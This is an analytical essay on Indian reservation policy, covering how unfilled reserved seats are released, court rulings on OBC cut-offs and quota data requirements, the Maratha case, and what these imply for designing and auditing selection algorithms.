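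An institution can leave an unfilled reserved seat vacant, add it to next year's quota, or release it to other applicants (which Indian lawyers call de-reservation). Suppose a department recruits for 100 posts a year and reserves 20 of them. Not counting those who win open posts, 12 eligible reserved-category candidates apply in each of the first two years and 30 in the third.

| Unfilled reserved posts | Reserved posts filled in three years | Other posts filled | Posts still empty |
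|---|---|---|---|
| Left vacant | 44 | 240 | 16 |
| Carried forward | 54 | 240 | 6 |
| Released | 44 | 256 | 0 |

Carrying posts forward, like the sub-quotas in *Davinder Singh*, helps only if the number of candidates rises. If it stays at 12, the backlog grows by eight posts a year.

The 81st Amendment of 2000, which excluded carried-forward vacancies from the 50 per cent ceiling on reservations, covers only public jobs. A job can be filled a year later, but a college seat is lost once the course has started, so in practice colleges choose between leaving reserved seats empty and releasing them to other candidates.

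The rules also differ by category. According to Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action*, nobody else may take unfilled SC and ST seats in jobs or colleges, while colleges, but not employers, may release unfilled OBC seats. In Himachal Pradesh, however, an unfilled SC medical seat goes first to an ST applicant and then to the open list, and in 2018 the state's High Court ordered a similar release of SC and ST seats in all the state's schools, colleges and universities.

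### Vacancies and "not suitable" candidates

According to figures the education ministry gave Parliament in March 2021, more than half of the teaching posts reserved for OBCs and about 40 per cent of those reserved for SC and ST were vacant in the central institutions that supplied data. Such counts do not separate posts for which nobody eligible applied from posts the institution never advertised or chose not to fill.

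Reserved-category applicants have long complained that selectors interview them, declare them "not suitable" and leave the post empty. The Supreme Court endorsed the complaint in 1997, in *Post-Graduate Institute of Medical Education and Research v. K. L. Narasimhan*. The judges called it "common knowledge" that selectors were passing over qualified SC and ST candidates and reporting that none were available. They suggested that selectors did this because the government might release the posts if the backlog exceeded half of the vacancies or lasted more than three years. The judges cited no data, so their remarks don't establish how often the complaint was justified.

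But a selection panel that prefers general-category candidates does have an incentive to reject a reserved candidate if the post then goes straight to the open list, because the panel gets the candidate it wanted. It gains nothing if the post lies vacant, and little if the post returns next year with the same reservation. Releasing unfilled posts fills the most seats, but it also gives selectors the strongest reason to find nobody suitable. A written exam with a published minimum mark leaves them less room to do so than an interview does.

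### Ten per cent below what?

Some of the judges who upheld the OBC quota in central colleges in *Ashoka Kumar Thakur* (2008) worried about academic standards. Justice Pasayat suggested, as an illustration, admitting OBC applicants with up to five marks below the general-category minimum. Justice Bhandari urged a gap of no more than ten marks out of 100 between the OBC and general cut-offs, and called this "only a recommendation". Both said that reserved seats still vacant should go to general-category students.

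P. V. Indiresan, a former director of one of the Indian Institutes of Technology and an opponent of the quota, asked the Supreme Court of India to turn the ten marks into a rule. Five judges replied with a short order, *P.V. Indiresan & Ors. versus Union of India* (2008), which set the maximum cut-off for OBCs at "10% below the cut-off marks of general category candidates". The judges also told institutions to try to fill their vacant OBC seats with other eligible students by the end of that month.

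"Cut-off marks" can mean either the minimum mark a college announces before anyone applies or the mark of the last person it admits. Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), a central university in Delhi, used the second meaning. It filled its general seats first, then admitted only OBC applicants whose marks were within 10 per cent of those of the last person admitted to a general seat, and gave the remaining OBC seats to general-category students.

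The judges later illustrated the effect with a college that has 100 places, 27 of them reserved for OBCs, and sets a minimum of 50 marks for general-category applicants and 45 for OBCs. The last person to win an open seat has 80 marks. Among the OBC applicants who did not win open seats, 20 have between 72 and 79 marks and 55 have between 46 and 71, so all 75 have reached the minimum. JNU's reading puts the cut-off at 72, so only 20 of the reserved seats go to OBC applicants and the other seven go to general-category applicants.

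JNU's threshold rises as competition for the open seats gets stronger. The quota therefore helps OBC applicants least in the most sought-after courses, where they are least likely to get in without it.

The university had doubts about this, and in June 2010 its deans decided to use announced minimums instead, such as 40 per cent for general-category applicants to research degrees and 36 per cent for OBCs. A students' association then threatened contempt proceedings, the university took legal advice, and within a month the deans had gone back to the old method. Two OBC students sued and won in the Delhi High Court. Indiresan, who had not been a party to their case, got permission to appeal.

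### The judgment of 2011

In *P.V. Indiresan vs Union of India & Ors* (2011), Justice Raveendran of the Supreme Court of India, one of the five judges who had signed the 2008 order, held that the order referred to minimum marks fixed in advance. A college may lower the OBC minimum by up to 10 per cent of the general-category minimum. If the general minimum is 50, the OBC minimum may be anywhere between 45 and 50, and if it is 40, the OBC minimum may not go below 36.

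Raveendran's reading of the earlier opinions has a weakness. Bhandari had predicted that, without the creamy layer, OBC cut-offs would "likely drop considerably in order to fill the 27% quota". A cut-off that drops until the seats are filled is the mark of the last person admitted. Raveendran quoted the passage but did not address this point.

His second argument, which did not depend on what anyone meant in 2008, was that JNU was in effect rewriting its eligibility rules after receiving the applications. An OBC applicant with 70 marks could lose a seat, even though the announced minimum was 40, because of a threshold that nobody could have known at the time of application. He called this "arbitrary and discriminatory".

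JNU turned away applicants who had met its published conditions while seats reserved for them were still empty. An ordinary cut-off exists because the seats run out. It is also unknown in advance, so uncertainty alone cannot have been the fault in JNU's cut-off.

The Court ruled that a college may convert an OBC seat into a general one only when no OBC applicant with the minimum marks is available. It did not disturb 2011 admissions in which colleges had already given such seats to other applicants. Bhandari had also wanted the government to set up a committee on the ten-mark gap. In the Ministry of Human Resource Development's *Cut Off Marks for OBC Students* (2012), a minister told Parliament that no such committee existed because of the judgment.

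The ruling settles how low the minimum mark may be, but not whether a particular minimum is a good one. The studies of colleges and railways found that entry marks predict later performance inconsistently.

### A cut-off that undoes itself

A threshold that depends on who gets in has a further problem. Suppose a college has two open seats and one OBC seat, and requires OBC applicants to be within ten marks of the last person to get an open seat. Three general-category applicants have 90, 80 and 72 marks, and an OBC applicant has 65.

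The applicants with 90 and 80 take the open seats, so the OBC cut-off is 70. The applicant with 65 fails, and the college releases the seat to the applicant with 72. That person now holds an open seat, which makes 72 the last open mark and 62 the cut-off. The OBC applicant qualifies after all. But if the college gives the seat back to the OBC applicant, the last open mark is 80 again, the cut-off returns to 70, and the applicant fails. (A gap of 10 per cent gives the same result, with cut-offs of 72 and 64.8.)

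None of the four ways of dealing with the third seat works.

| Third seat | Problem |
|---|---|
| To the OBC applicant (65), as an OBC seat | The cut-off is 70, so the applicant is not eligible |
| To the general applicant (72), as a released seat | The cut-off is 62, so the college has refused an eligible OBC applicant |
| To the OBC applicant (65), as a released seat | The applicant with 72 has a better claim to an open seat |
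| To nobody | The seat is wasted although two people want it |

Aygün and Turhan prove the general result with a similar example. They keep the over-and-above principle and within-category fairness, which here also means that nobody loses an open seat to a lower scorer. They add two newer requirements, that OBC applicants get OBC seats if and only if they reach the cut-off and that unfilled OBC seats go to other applicants. If released seats count as open seats when the cut-off is calculated, no procedure can satisfy all four requirements for every set of applicants. With these seats and rivals, the contradiction arises only if the OBC applicant's mark is from 62 up to 70. An OBC applicant with 71 would get the seat, and one with 60 would lose it.

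JNU avoided the loop by calculating the cut-off from the original open seats alone. In the example, the applicant with 72 gets the seat and the OBC applicant stays ineligible. Changing the set of applicants still produces a strange result. Suppose there are two open and two OBC seats, three general applicants with 80, 74 and 72, and two OBC applicants with 68 and 67. The top two general applicants get the open seats, which sets the cut-off at 64, so both OBC applicants get in and the applicant with 72 does not.

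If a general applicant with 90 also applies, the open seats go to the applicants with 90 and 80, and the cut-off rises to 70. Both OBC applicants now fall below it, so the college releases their seats to the applicants with 74 and 72. The applicant with 72 gets in because a stronger competitor applied.

This matters when many colleges fill their seats together through deferred acceptance, as India's engineering colleges do. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each college provisionally holds the best and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. Rejections are final, which is safe only if a college never wants back someone it has rejected. Under JNU's rule, a college might reject the applicant with 72 early on and want that person back when the applicant with 90 applied.

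If a college does not release unfilled reserved seats, a moving cut-off can be even worse. In another of Aygün and Turhan's examples, a college has one open seat and two OBC seats. One general applicant has a mark of 90, and two OBC applicants have 85 and 84. All three get in. If a general applicant with 100 also applies, the OBC cut-off rises from 80 to 90, and the college admits only that applicant and leaves two seats empty.

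Aygün and Turhan prove that a minimum mark fixed in advance removes these problems, however the college then allocates the released seats. But when JNU's threshold would have been higher than the fixed minimum, JNU's method selects a group with marks at least as good, because it gives more OBC seats to higher-scoring applicants from outside the category. Both methods admit the same number of people, as long as the college fills the released seats last.

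### Where a released seat goes

*P. V. Indiresan* decided when a college may release a seat, but not at what point in the admissions process the college should fill it. Suppose a college has seven seats, of which three are open, one is for SC, one is for ST and two are for OBC, and the minimum mark for OBC applicants is 80. Eight people apply and only one is OBC, so one OBC seat is free.

| Applicant | Released seat filled last | Released seat added to the open seats |
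|---|---|---|
| General, 100, 99 and 98 | Open seats | Open seats |
| SC, 97 | SC seat | Open seat |
| General, 96 | Released seat | No seat |
| OBC, 85 | OBC seat | OBC seat |
| ST, 84 | ST seat | ST seat |
| SC, 83 | No seat | SC seat |

If the college adds the released seat to the open ones and starts again, the SC applicant with 97 takes it, which frees the SC seat for the applicant with 83. If it fills the released seat last, the applicant with 97 already has the SC seat, so the released seat goes to the best remaining applicant, who has 96. Aygün and Turhan prove that filling released seats last always produces a list at least as good on marks, position by position, as any other placement they consider, and they recommend it for that reason.

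The recommendation has a drawback that the theorem does not cover. The SC applicant with 97 outscores someone on an open seat but still uses up the SC quota, which the over-and-above principle normally prevents. Aygün and Turhan apply that principle only to the three original open seats. But the Supreme Court said that unfilled OBC seats "shall be converted into general category seats", and on the natural reading a converted seat is an open seat like the others. That favours adding the converted seat at the start, which would give the seventh place to the SC applicant with 83.

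India's engineering institutes add released seats at the start. *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019) describes their system, which Surender Baswana and other computer scientists designed. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and other centrally funded colleges used to admit students separately, so one student could hold two offers and leave a seat unused. Since 2015 they have shared one process based on deferred acceptance. Over its first four years, vacancies fell substantially at the IITs and more modestly at the other colleges.

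*How to De-Reserve Reserves* (2021), an earlier paper by Aygün and Turhan, describes how the system handles unfilled OBC seats. The system runs the whole allocation with the original quotas, moves any vacant OBC seats to the open category, and reruns the allocation for all applicants. One rerun may not be enough, because an extra open seat can go to an OBC student who was holding an OBC seat, which leaves that seat empty. The process stops when no OBC seat is vacant.

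Baswana's team had first proposed letting everyone compete for OBC seats but ranking all OBC applicants ahead of the rest, which would have needed only one run. According to Aygün and Turhan, the authorities refused because the open cut-off might have ended up below the OBC one. The same reversal appears in the table when the college fills the released seat last, with an open cut-off of 96 and an SC cut-off of 97. Repeating the whole allocation is a laborious way to avoid this, but the institutes publish their cut-offs, and a higher bar for SC applicants than for everyone else would be hard to defend.

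### The empty seat at Panchkula

In a recent case, nobody had decided beforehand who could release an unfilled reserved seat. Aditi Panwar, a general-category doctor, ranked 142nd in a 2025 entrance test for specialist training in radiology. A government hospital in Panchkula, Haryana, had one radiology seat, which was reserved for an OBC candidate, but no OBC candidate had passed. Panwar still listed it as her first choice. She refused a seat at a private hospital and went to court.

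The examination board said it had no power to release the seat. Haryana said the board did. The central government first left the decision to the board and later said the decision was Haryana's. In June 2025 a single judge ordered the board to offer the seat, in order of merit, to everyone who had listed it.

In *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar*, decided on 18 May 2026, two Delhi High Court judges disagreed on an appeal over the release of an empty OBC seat. Justice Shukla relied on *P. V. Indiresan* and would have upheld the release, with the order directed to the central government. He reasoned that an empty seat helped no OBC candidate and that the country was short of doctors. Justice Hari Shankar held that a court cannot release a reserved seat unless a law or a binding government instruction provides for it. He added that the board already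 planned to move such seats to a separate pool for doctors without a diploma, where this one would still be reserved for an OBC candidate.

Aygün and Turhan cite the May judgment as confirming the rule in *P. V. Indiresan*, but it was a split decision, and a third judge, Justice Mehta, disagreed with it on 29 July. His ruling, the Delhi High Court's final one, dismissed Panwar's claim. He reasoned that many better-ranked doctors might have wanted the Panchkula seat but left it off their lists because it was reserved, so releasing it afterwards would reward the one person who had ignored the rule. He told the board that in future, if fewer reserved-category candidates pass than there are reserved seats, it must get the state's approval and release the surplus before candidates make their choices. Once they have chosen, no court may order a release.

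Neither Hari Shankar nor Mehta discussed *P. V. Indiresan*, but Mehta's answer is a sensible addition to that judgment because it sets a time for the decision as well as a condition. The answer does not cover seats that fall empty later, for instance because a successful candidate never turns up. The Panchkula seat stayed empty because the court had frozen it in July 2025 and half of the two-year course had passed by the time Mehta ruled.

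### When an algorithm cannot meet its constraint

A minimum score can cancel a fairness constraint without anyone touching the constraint. Let q(g) be a group's quota and E(g) the number of its members who reach the minimum and have not won an open place. The number of reserved places the group fills is

min(q(g), E(g)).

In the judges' example, q is 27 in every version of the rule, but raising the OBC threshold from 45 to 72 cuts E from 75 to 20. An auditor who checked only the quota in the program would miss this change.

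Screening models do the same thing in hiring. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and a first program passes 50 people from group A and 10 from group B. A second program then selects a fifth of the remaining people in each group, which is 10 from A and two from B. The second program's selection rates are equal, but the overall rates are 10 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. The equal-rate constraint should apply to everyone who applied.

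A minimum score also weakens a quota's protection against a biased exam, because members of the group must then meet a fixed standard instead of only competing with each other. If the general minimum is 50 and the group's is 45, the lower minimum offsets a bias of at most five marks.

Many thresholds in software depend on the applicants, such as a cut-off at the median score or at ten points below the lowest selected score. If the selection also affects the threshold, the program can loop without settling on a result. In the example with two open seats, a program that keeps recalculating would alternate forever between the applicants with 72 and 65. If a programmer stops it after a fixed number of rounds, the winner depends on whether that number is odd or even. A designer can find such faults by adding applicants one at a time to small test cases and checking that the number of filled places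 never falls and that nobody who was previously rejected gets in.

Fixing the minimum beforehand prevents the loop but may leave seats empty if the exam turns out to be hard. In September 2023 the health ministry cut the qualifying percentile for postgraduate medical seats to zero in every category to fill them. Lowering the minimum late is less unfair than raising it late, since nobody who had qualified loses their eligibility, but it still disadvantages people who would have applied had they known about the lower minimum. A designer could instead set the minimum based on an earlier year's applicants, which accounts for the exam's difficulty without depending on the current selection.

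The designer also has to decide what happens when the constraint cannot be met. If a program must choose 27 OBC applicants above the minimum and only 20 exist, standard optimisation software reports that there is no solution. A common fix is to replace the requirement with a penalty, such as ten marks off the total score for each missing OBC applicant. This changes the policy even when there are enough applicants. The program would then give a seat to a non-OBC applicant with more than 75 over an eligible OBC applicant with 65, whereas *P. V. Indiresan* forbids releasing the seat while an eligible OBC applicant wants it.

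The penalty works like the ten-mark bonus for OBC applicants that the economists Sönmez and Ünver proposed in 2022 as a reading of *Thakur*. Aygün and Turhan point out that such a bonus doesn't keep the cut-offs within ten marks of each other either. In their example, the bonus lets an OBC applicant with 89 marks beat a general applicant with 98 for the OBC seat. The open cut-off is 100, so the gap is 11 marks.

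A program can follow the Indian rule by counting the eligible applicants first and lowering the quota only if there are too few. The designer must specify whether the surplus places stay empty, carry over or go to others, and if they go to others, whether the program fills them first or last. Applicants need to know this before they state their preferences, and Panwar's rivals did not know it. The program should also report the original quota and the shortfall, because the lowered quota will always appear to have been met.

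## The data that must justify a quota: Nagaraj (2006) and the Maratha case (2021)

A government has to decide which groups get a quota before officials or a program can fill it. For quotas in public jobs, Article 16(4) requires the government to form the opinion that a class is backward and under-represented. Judges have examined how governments reach that opinion since the 1960s, and in 2006 they began to require numerical data.

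### How the Mandal Commission scored castes

India's first national commission on backward classes reported in 1955. The government thought the commission had counted too many people as backward and preferred economic tests to caste, and in 1961 it told the states to choose their own criteria. The second commission, under B. P. Mandal, returned to caste as the test in 1980. It called castes "the building blocks of the Hindu social structure" and held that a government could reserve posts for a caste that was backward as a whole.

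The Commission's surveyors visited two villages and one urban block in nearly every district. The Commission then marked each caste yes or no on each of its eleven indicators, mostly by checking whether the caste was at least 25 per cent worse off than its state's average.

| Type | Indicators | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Others regard the caste as backward; it lives mainly by manual labour; more of its members marry before 17; more of its women work | 3 |
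| Educational | More of its children never attend school; more drop out; fewer finish secondary school | 2 |
| Economic | Families own less; more live in mud houses; most households fetch water from over half a kilometre away; more borrow for daily needs | 1 |

A caste that met s social, e educational and m economic indicators counted as backward if

3s + 2e + m ≥ 11.

The weights alone determined whether some castes qualified. A caste that met all four social indicators scored 12 and qualified, even if its children were as well educated as anyone's. A caste that met all seven educational and economic indicators scored 10 and failed, though seven of eleven would have passed comfortably with equal weights. No caste could qualify without at least one social indicator, which fits a clause that the judges in *Indra Sawhney* read as mainly about social backwardness.

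Some of the indicators are also out of date. In 1980, a high share of working women in a caste usually meant that families were too poor to keep them at home. Today, a caste whose women work as teachers and engineers would meet the same indicator.

The Commission's estimate of population was cruder. No census since 1931 had counted every caste, so it took the shares of the forward Hindu castes from 1931 and treated what was left as backward:

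100 − 22.56 (SC and ST) − 16.16 (non-Hindus) − 17.58 (forward Hindu castes) = 43.70

That was about 52 per cent of Hindus. The Commission assumed the same proportion among non-Hindus, which added 8.40 points and brought the total to 52 per cent of all Indians. The method assumed that every caste had grown at the same rate for half a century, and it counted any forward caste the Commission overlooked as backward. These errors did not change the size of the central quota, which the Commission set to fit under the 50 per cent ceiling. But an estimate made by subtraction cannot show how many people belong to each backward caste.

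### Newer counts

States have tried to fill the gap. Telangana surveyed almost its whole population between November 2024 and February 2025, and reported that backward classes made up 56 per cent. An expert group led by B. Sudershan Reddy, a retired Supreme Court judge, then built an index that ranks 242 castes on 42 indicators. Because the survey went to nearly every household, the index could cover small castes that Mandal's sample of villages would have missed.

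In March 2025 the legislature passed bills to raise the backward-class quota to 42 per cent, and the state had sent them for the President's assent by the time the experts delivered the index in July. The index therefore cannot have been the reason for the 42 per cent, though it may still be useful for dividing a quota among castes. In October the Telangana High Court suspended a quota of the same size in local elections.

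Figures from such surveys are easy to misread. Bihar's 2023 survey found that 0.98 per cent of people in the state's extremely backward classes, which make up 36 per cent of the population, had a government job. Singh and Ranjan, in *Caste Census Data for a Just Republic*, report this figure as the classes' share of all government jobs, and say that the forward castes hold 75 per cent. A group's share of the jobs is its population share multiplied by its rate of government employment, divided by the rate for the whole state.

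| Group in Bihar | Share of population | Members with a government job | Share of government jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General category | 15.5% | 3.19% | 32% |
| Backward classes | 27.1% | 1.75% | 30% |
| Extremely backward classes | 36.0% | 0.98% | 23% |
| Scheduled Castes | 19.7% | 1.13% | 14% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.7% | 1.37% | 1% |

The general category holds twice its population share, which is a large advantage but less than half of what Singh and Ranjan report.

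The government notified the questions for the 2027 census on 14 August 2026 and scheduled the count for September in the snow-bound north and later elsewhere (The Pioneer, *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time*, 2026). People will name their caste in their own words, as they did in the 2011 survey, whose answers proved unusable. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, reports that opposition leaders have objected to the lack of a caste list for each state. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, predicts that people in the OBC and general categories will remain invisible in the results.

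That prediction is plausible because, as Sharma points out, OBC is an administrative category, not a caste. To count OBCs, officials must match every answer to the official lists, and the lists differ. At the time of the Maratha case, Punjab's own list had 71 classes, while the central list for Punjab had 68. Counting Scheduled Castes and Tribes does not raise this problem, because enumerators have asked about them separately for decades.

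### Nagaraj and the promotion quotas

The data requirement arose from a dispute over the promotion quotas that Parliament had restored for SC and ST employees in 1995 and protected with further amendments. In *M. Nagaraj v. Union of India* (2006), five judges upheld the amendments but attached conditions. The Supreme Court of India's *Jarnail Singh & Others versus Lachhmi Narain Gupta & Others* (2018) reproduces the main passage. A state that reserves promotions "has to collect quantifiable data showing backwardness of the class" and its inadequate representation in public employment, and must also maintain the efficiency of administration.

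The judges in *Nagaraj* did not define adequate representation or say how to measure efficiency. High Courts then struck down the promotion quotas of Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh for lack of data, and the Supreme Court agreed. In 2012 the central government proposed another constitutional amendment to remove the data requirement. It told Parliament that the data were difficult to collect and that there was "uncertainty on the methodology". The upper house passed the amendment, but the lower house never did.

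In *Jarnail Singh*, five judges held that the state no longer had to prove that SCs and STs were backward. Castes and tribes are on the President's lists because they are the most backward groups in the country, and the nine judges in *Indra Sawhney* had already said that no further test of backwardness applied to them. The state still needed data on their representation in the particular cadre, meaning the set of posts at one grade of a service.

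The Attorney General also asked the judges to adopt population share as the measure of adequate representation. They refused, drawing the same contrast with legislative seats as *Indra Sawhney* and adding that efficiency might require a lower share in higher posts. A state must therefore measure representation in each cadre without a benchmark for adequacy, and it learns whether a court accepts its assessment only after it has made the promotions.

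In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down Karnataka's law on the seniority of employees promoted through the quota, because the state did not have the data *Nagaraj* required. The state commissioned a study of 31 departments and passed a new law, which two judges upheld in *B. K. Pavitra v. Union of India* (2019). They accepted data from a sample of departments and held that a court should not replace a government's reasonable opinion with its own. But the study had sorted posts into four broad groups, A to D, and in January 2022 three judges held that *Pavitra* had been wrong to accept group figures instead of figures for each cadre.

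The 2022 ruling has a good reason behind it, since figures for a whole group may not show that SC employees are absent from its senior posts. But small cadres raise the same difficulty as the small castes on the OBC list. If 15 per cent of suitable employees are SC and nobody discriminates, a cadre of ten posts will still have no SC member about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰). A state with many small cadres would learn more by pooling similar ones across departments.

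### Who should bear the burden of proof

Bhaskar and Kumar, in *Promotions, Creamy Layer, and the Reservation Debate*, argue that the *Nagaraj* conditions undid the amendments the judges claimed to uphold. They also find it inconsistent that the judges admitted the debate about merit before them had taken place in an "empirical vacuum", yet made efficiency a condition without defining it. Bhaskar and Kumar cite the studies of the railways and the civil service. These studies support the point that the judges assumed a loss of efficiency nobody had demonstrated, though they do not prove that quotas never reduce efficiency.

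According to Supreme Court Observer, the judges examined the Mandal report intensively but were more accommodating towards the Sinho report, the basis for the EWS quota.

The best reply to these critics is the case of the Jats, a large and politically organised farming caste of northern India. In March 2014, just before a general election, the central government added Jats in nine states to its OBC list, against the advice of the National Commission for Backward Classes. In *Ram Singh v. Union of India* (2015), two judges struck down the addition. They held that a decision affecting so many people's rights needed current evidence, "not outdated and antiquated data". They also refused to let a group join just because better-off groups were already on the list, since one wrong inclusion would then justify the next. Without some burden of proof, any caste with enough votes could join a quota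 at the expense of the weaker castes already sharing it.

The judges in *Ram Singh* went further than the case required. They said that backwardness should no longer be determined by mathematical formulae that combine social, economic and educational indicators. The Mandal index is such a formula, and it produced much of the existing list. They also rejected a group's reputation as a test, which is the first of Mandal's social indicators.

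The critics and the judges were mostly thinking of different groups. A government that wants to please Jats has every reason to gather evidence for them, so a demand for evidence does them little harm if their claim is good. An SC clerk waiting for promotion depends on an employer who already holds the staff records but may not bother to count them, and if the employer does nothing, the clerk loses the quota. In the creamy-layer litigation, the Kerala High Court made the government bear the consequences of official inaction. That approach would suit promotions too, because the quota would continue until the state produced figures showing that it should end.

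### Three ways to count the Marathas

The Marathas, a landowning caste, make up an estimated 30 per cent of Maharashtra's population. Between 1955 and 2008, three national and three state commissions declined to class them as backward. In November 2018 a state commission under M. G. Gaikwad found that they were backward, and the legislature immediately reserved 16 per cent of college places and public jobs for them. The Bombay High Court reduced this to 12 per cent of college places and 13 per cent of jobs.

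Five Supreme Court judges struck the quota down on 5 May 2021. The case is usually cited as *Jaishri Laxmanrao Patil v. Chief Minister*, but Justice Ashok Bhushan's main opinion is in *Vishnuji P. Mishra versus The State of Maharashtra*, one of the joined appeals. The judges agreed that the state had no extraordinary situation to justify exceeding the 50 per cent ceiling. Bhushan also reworked the Commission's figures on state employees as of August 2018. The table adds a middle calculation that neither he nor the Commission made.

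| Grade | Marathas in post | Share of all sanctioned posts (Commission) | Share of all filled posts | Share of filled open posts (Court) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest) | 9,321 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 33.2% |
| B | 9,057 | 10.9% | 15.2% | 29.0% |
| C | 153,224 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| D | 36,387 | 12.1% | 18.2% | 36.5% |
| All | 207,989 | 14.6% | 19.1% | 36.3% |

The Commission calculated shares of all the posts the state had authorised, including 329,081 that were vacant. This understates every group's share, because nobody holds a vacant post. Bhushan objected instead to the inclusion of reserved posts. Marathas had no quota and could not compete for those posts, so he counted only the open ones and found the Maratha share "adequate and satisfactory".

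Marathas held roughly three-fifths of a proportionate share of posts, by either of two calculations. The first compares their share of the open posts, 36 per cent, with their share of the people without a quota. If the reserved groups were 52 per cent of the population, the same as their share of posts, Marathas would be 30 of the remaining 48 points, or 62.5 per cent. The second compares their 19 per cent of all filled posts with their 30 per cent of the whole population. Comparing 36 per cent of the open posts with 30 per cent of the population would wrongly suggest that they had more than their share, because it excludes the reserved posts but still counts the reserved groups.

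Bhushan's legal answer was that Article 16(4) requires adequate, not proportionate, representation, and that the Commission had confused the two. *Indra Sawhney* supports this. But if population share is not the test, a percentage alone cannot show adequacy. Bhushan's opinion does not explain why 33 per cent is enough or what would be too little.

The stronger evidence for the result is that Marathas won all these posts without a quota and held more of them than the Scheduled Castes (143,387) or the main OBC category (135,971). They had supplied 12 of 17 chief ministers and 55 per cent of the state's legislators from 1962 to 2004, and they controlled 86 of its 105 sugar factories. Nobody disputed these figures in court. The Commission replied that political dominance does not settle whether a community is socially and educationally backward. That is logically fair, but Article 16(4) is meant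 to share state power with groups kept out of it, and Marathas were not among them.

The finding that Marathas were not educationally backward is much less secure. They took between 14 and 21 per cent of the open engineering places, depending on the level, but under 6 per cent of open admissions to other degree courses over three years (85,693 of 1,529,572). At the university in Pune they held 11 of 155 open teaching posts, or 7 per cent. Bhushan called the admission figures "not negligible". Those figures may be too low, since open-category students have little reason to state their caste, but he did not reject them on that ground.

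Six earlier bodies had found that Marathas were not backward, and he also faulted the Commission for not showing how they had fallen behind since then. That is a sensible requirement for any reclassification, provided that the earlier findings were sound.

In February 2024 Maharashtra legislated another quota for Marathas, set at 10 per cent, after a new commission under Justice Sunil Shukre surveyed about 15.8 million households in a few weeks. Opponents challenged the law in the Bombay High Court.

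### Lists that grow

In *Indra Sawhney* the judges told governments to create permanent bodies to hear claims for inclusion in the lists of backward classes and complaints about wrong inclusion. They expected "periodic revision of these lists to exclude those who have ceased to be backward". A 1993 law required the central government to revise its OBC list every ten years. Parliament repealed that law in 2018, when it gave the National Commission for Backward Classes constitutional status, and left the ten-year rule out of the new provisions.

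The central list began with 1,238 classes in 1993 and had 2,633 entries when the Rohini Commission examined it. Part of the growth came from states that the first lists did not cover. Groups have rarely lost their status. The clearest examples are the Jats, who lost it in 2015, and 77 classes in West Bengal, whose status the Calcutta High Court cancelled in May 2024. In both cases, judges found that the groups had been added improperly, not that they had caught up.

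Karnataka's experience suggests why governments avoid such findings. In 1986 a state commission recommended dropping the Vokkaligas, a powerful farming caste, from the list of backward classes, and the government rejected the report after protests. The state's 2015 caste survey reached the cabinet only a decade later, and Vokkaliga and Lingayat leaders objected to its figures. In June 2025 the government shelved that survey, the only one it had, and ordered a new one, saying that state law requires the lists to be revised every ten years and the data were now too old.

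A group that wants to join the list must produce current evidence, while a group already on it need not produce any. Judges have made joining harder by presuming that, in Bhushan's words, "all communities and castes have marched towards advancement". Even if they have, the gap between two castes stays the same when both advance equally. Mandal's indicators measure such gaps by comparing each caste with the state average. Under a relative test, some castes will always be well below average, so the list may never empty. Under a fixed standard, such as a given rate of school completion, groups could leave the list once they met the standard.

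### Benchmarks and review dates for an algorithm

A designer who writes a minimum share into an algorithm needs a benchmark population, and the Maratha figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of working-age people in a city, 20 per cent of those with the required qualification and 10 per cent of those who apply through a recruitment platform, and gets 12 per cent of the jobs. Its share of the jobs is then 120 per cent of its share of applicants, 60 per cent of its share of qualified people and 40 per cent of its share of the working-age population.

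The applicant benchmark tests the platform's selection, while the benchmark of qualified people also includes those the platform discouraged from applying. The population benchmark includes the effects of schooling, which a recruiter did not cause but a government may want to correct. The designer should choose a benchmark before seeing the results and use the same population for the numerator and the denominator.

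The constraint also needs a review date and a question to settle at that review. A group's share of places under a quota is weak evidence of whether it still needs one, since the quota may be what keeps the share high. Bhushan's focus on open posts was useful because it showed what Marathas won without a quota. A designer can similarly rerun the selection without the constraint. In the ten-applicant example, the reserved categories' posts would fall from three to one.

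Somebody must also decide what happens if the review never takes place. If the constraint lapses automatically, an operator who dislikes it can end it by collecting no data, much as states lost their promotion quotas after *Nagaraj*. If it continues, it may remain after it is no longer needed, like an entry on the OBC list. Where the operator holds the data, continuing the constraint seems the better default, because the operator is the one who can end the delay.

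### Auditing for caste without caste data

This kind of review is mostly impossible for the algorithms already in use in India. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, state that no system deployed there has performance data by caste. Public recruiters do know which applicants claim a reserved category, so the data gap is widest in private lending and hiring, and for individual castes within a category.

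Leaving caste out of a model's inputs does not stop it from affecting the results. Surnames often indicate caste, and so do postcodes, because castes have tended to live apart. A person's college, occupation and contacts give further clues. If a developer deletes the surname, the model can still infer much the same information from the postcode.

Recording everyone's caste would make an audit easy, but it would also create a file that a landlord, an employer or a hostile official could misuse. According to *Caste returns to census after 1931* (Kumar, 2026), the 2027 census form includes questions on caste, passport details, the number of bank accounts and the Aadhaar number, India's biometric identity number. The Census Act bars outsiders from inspecting individual records, so an auditor could use the census only for totals by area.

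Darapaneni and colleagues propose auditing without recording anyone's caste. An auditor can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in surname, or compare a system's results across postcodes with different caste compositions. Both methods are inexpensive and worth using, but they can mislead. For example, a model that ignores surnames but penalises applicants from certain postcodes would pass the surname test.

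The comparison across postcodes can also err in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the gap between castes. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts. In one, 20 per cent of applicants are SC and the lender approves 50 per cent of applicants from every caste. In the other, 40 per cent are SC and it approves 40 per cent from every caste. An auditor who sees only the district totals and fits a straight line to them would estimate that the lender approves 10 per cent of SC applicants and 60 per cent of the others. The true rates are 43 per cent for SC applicants and 46 per cent for the others.

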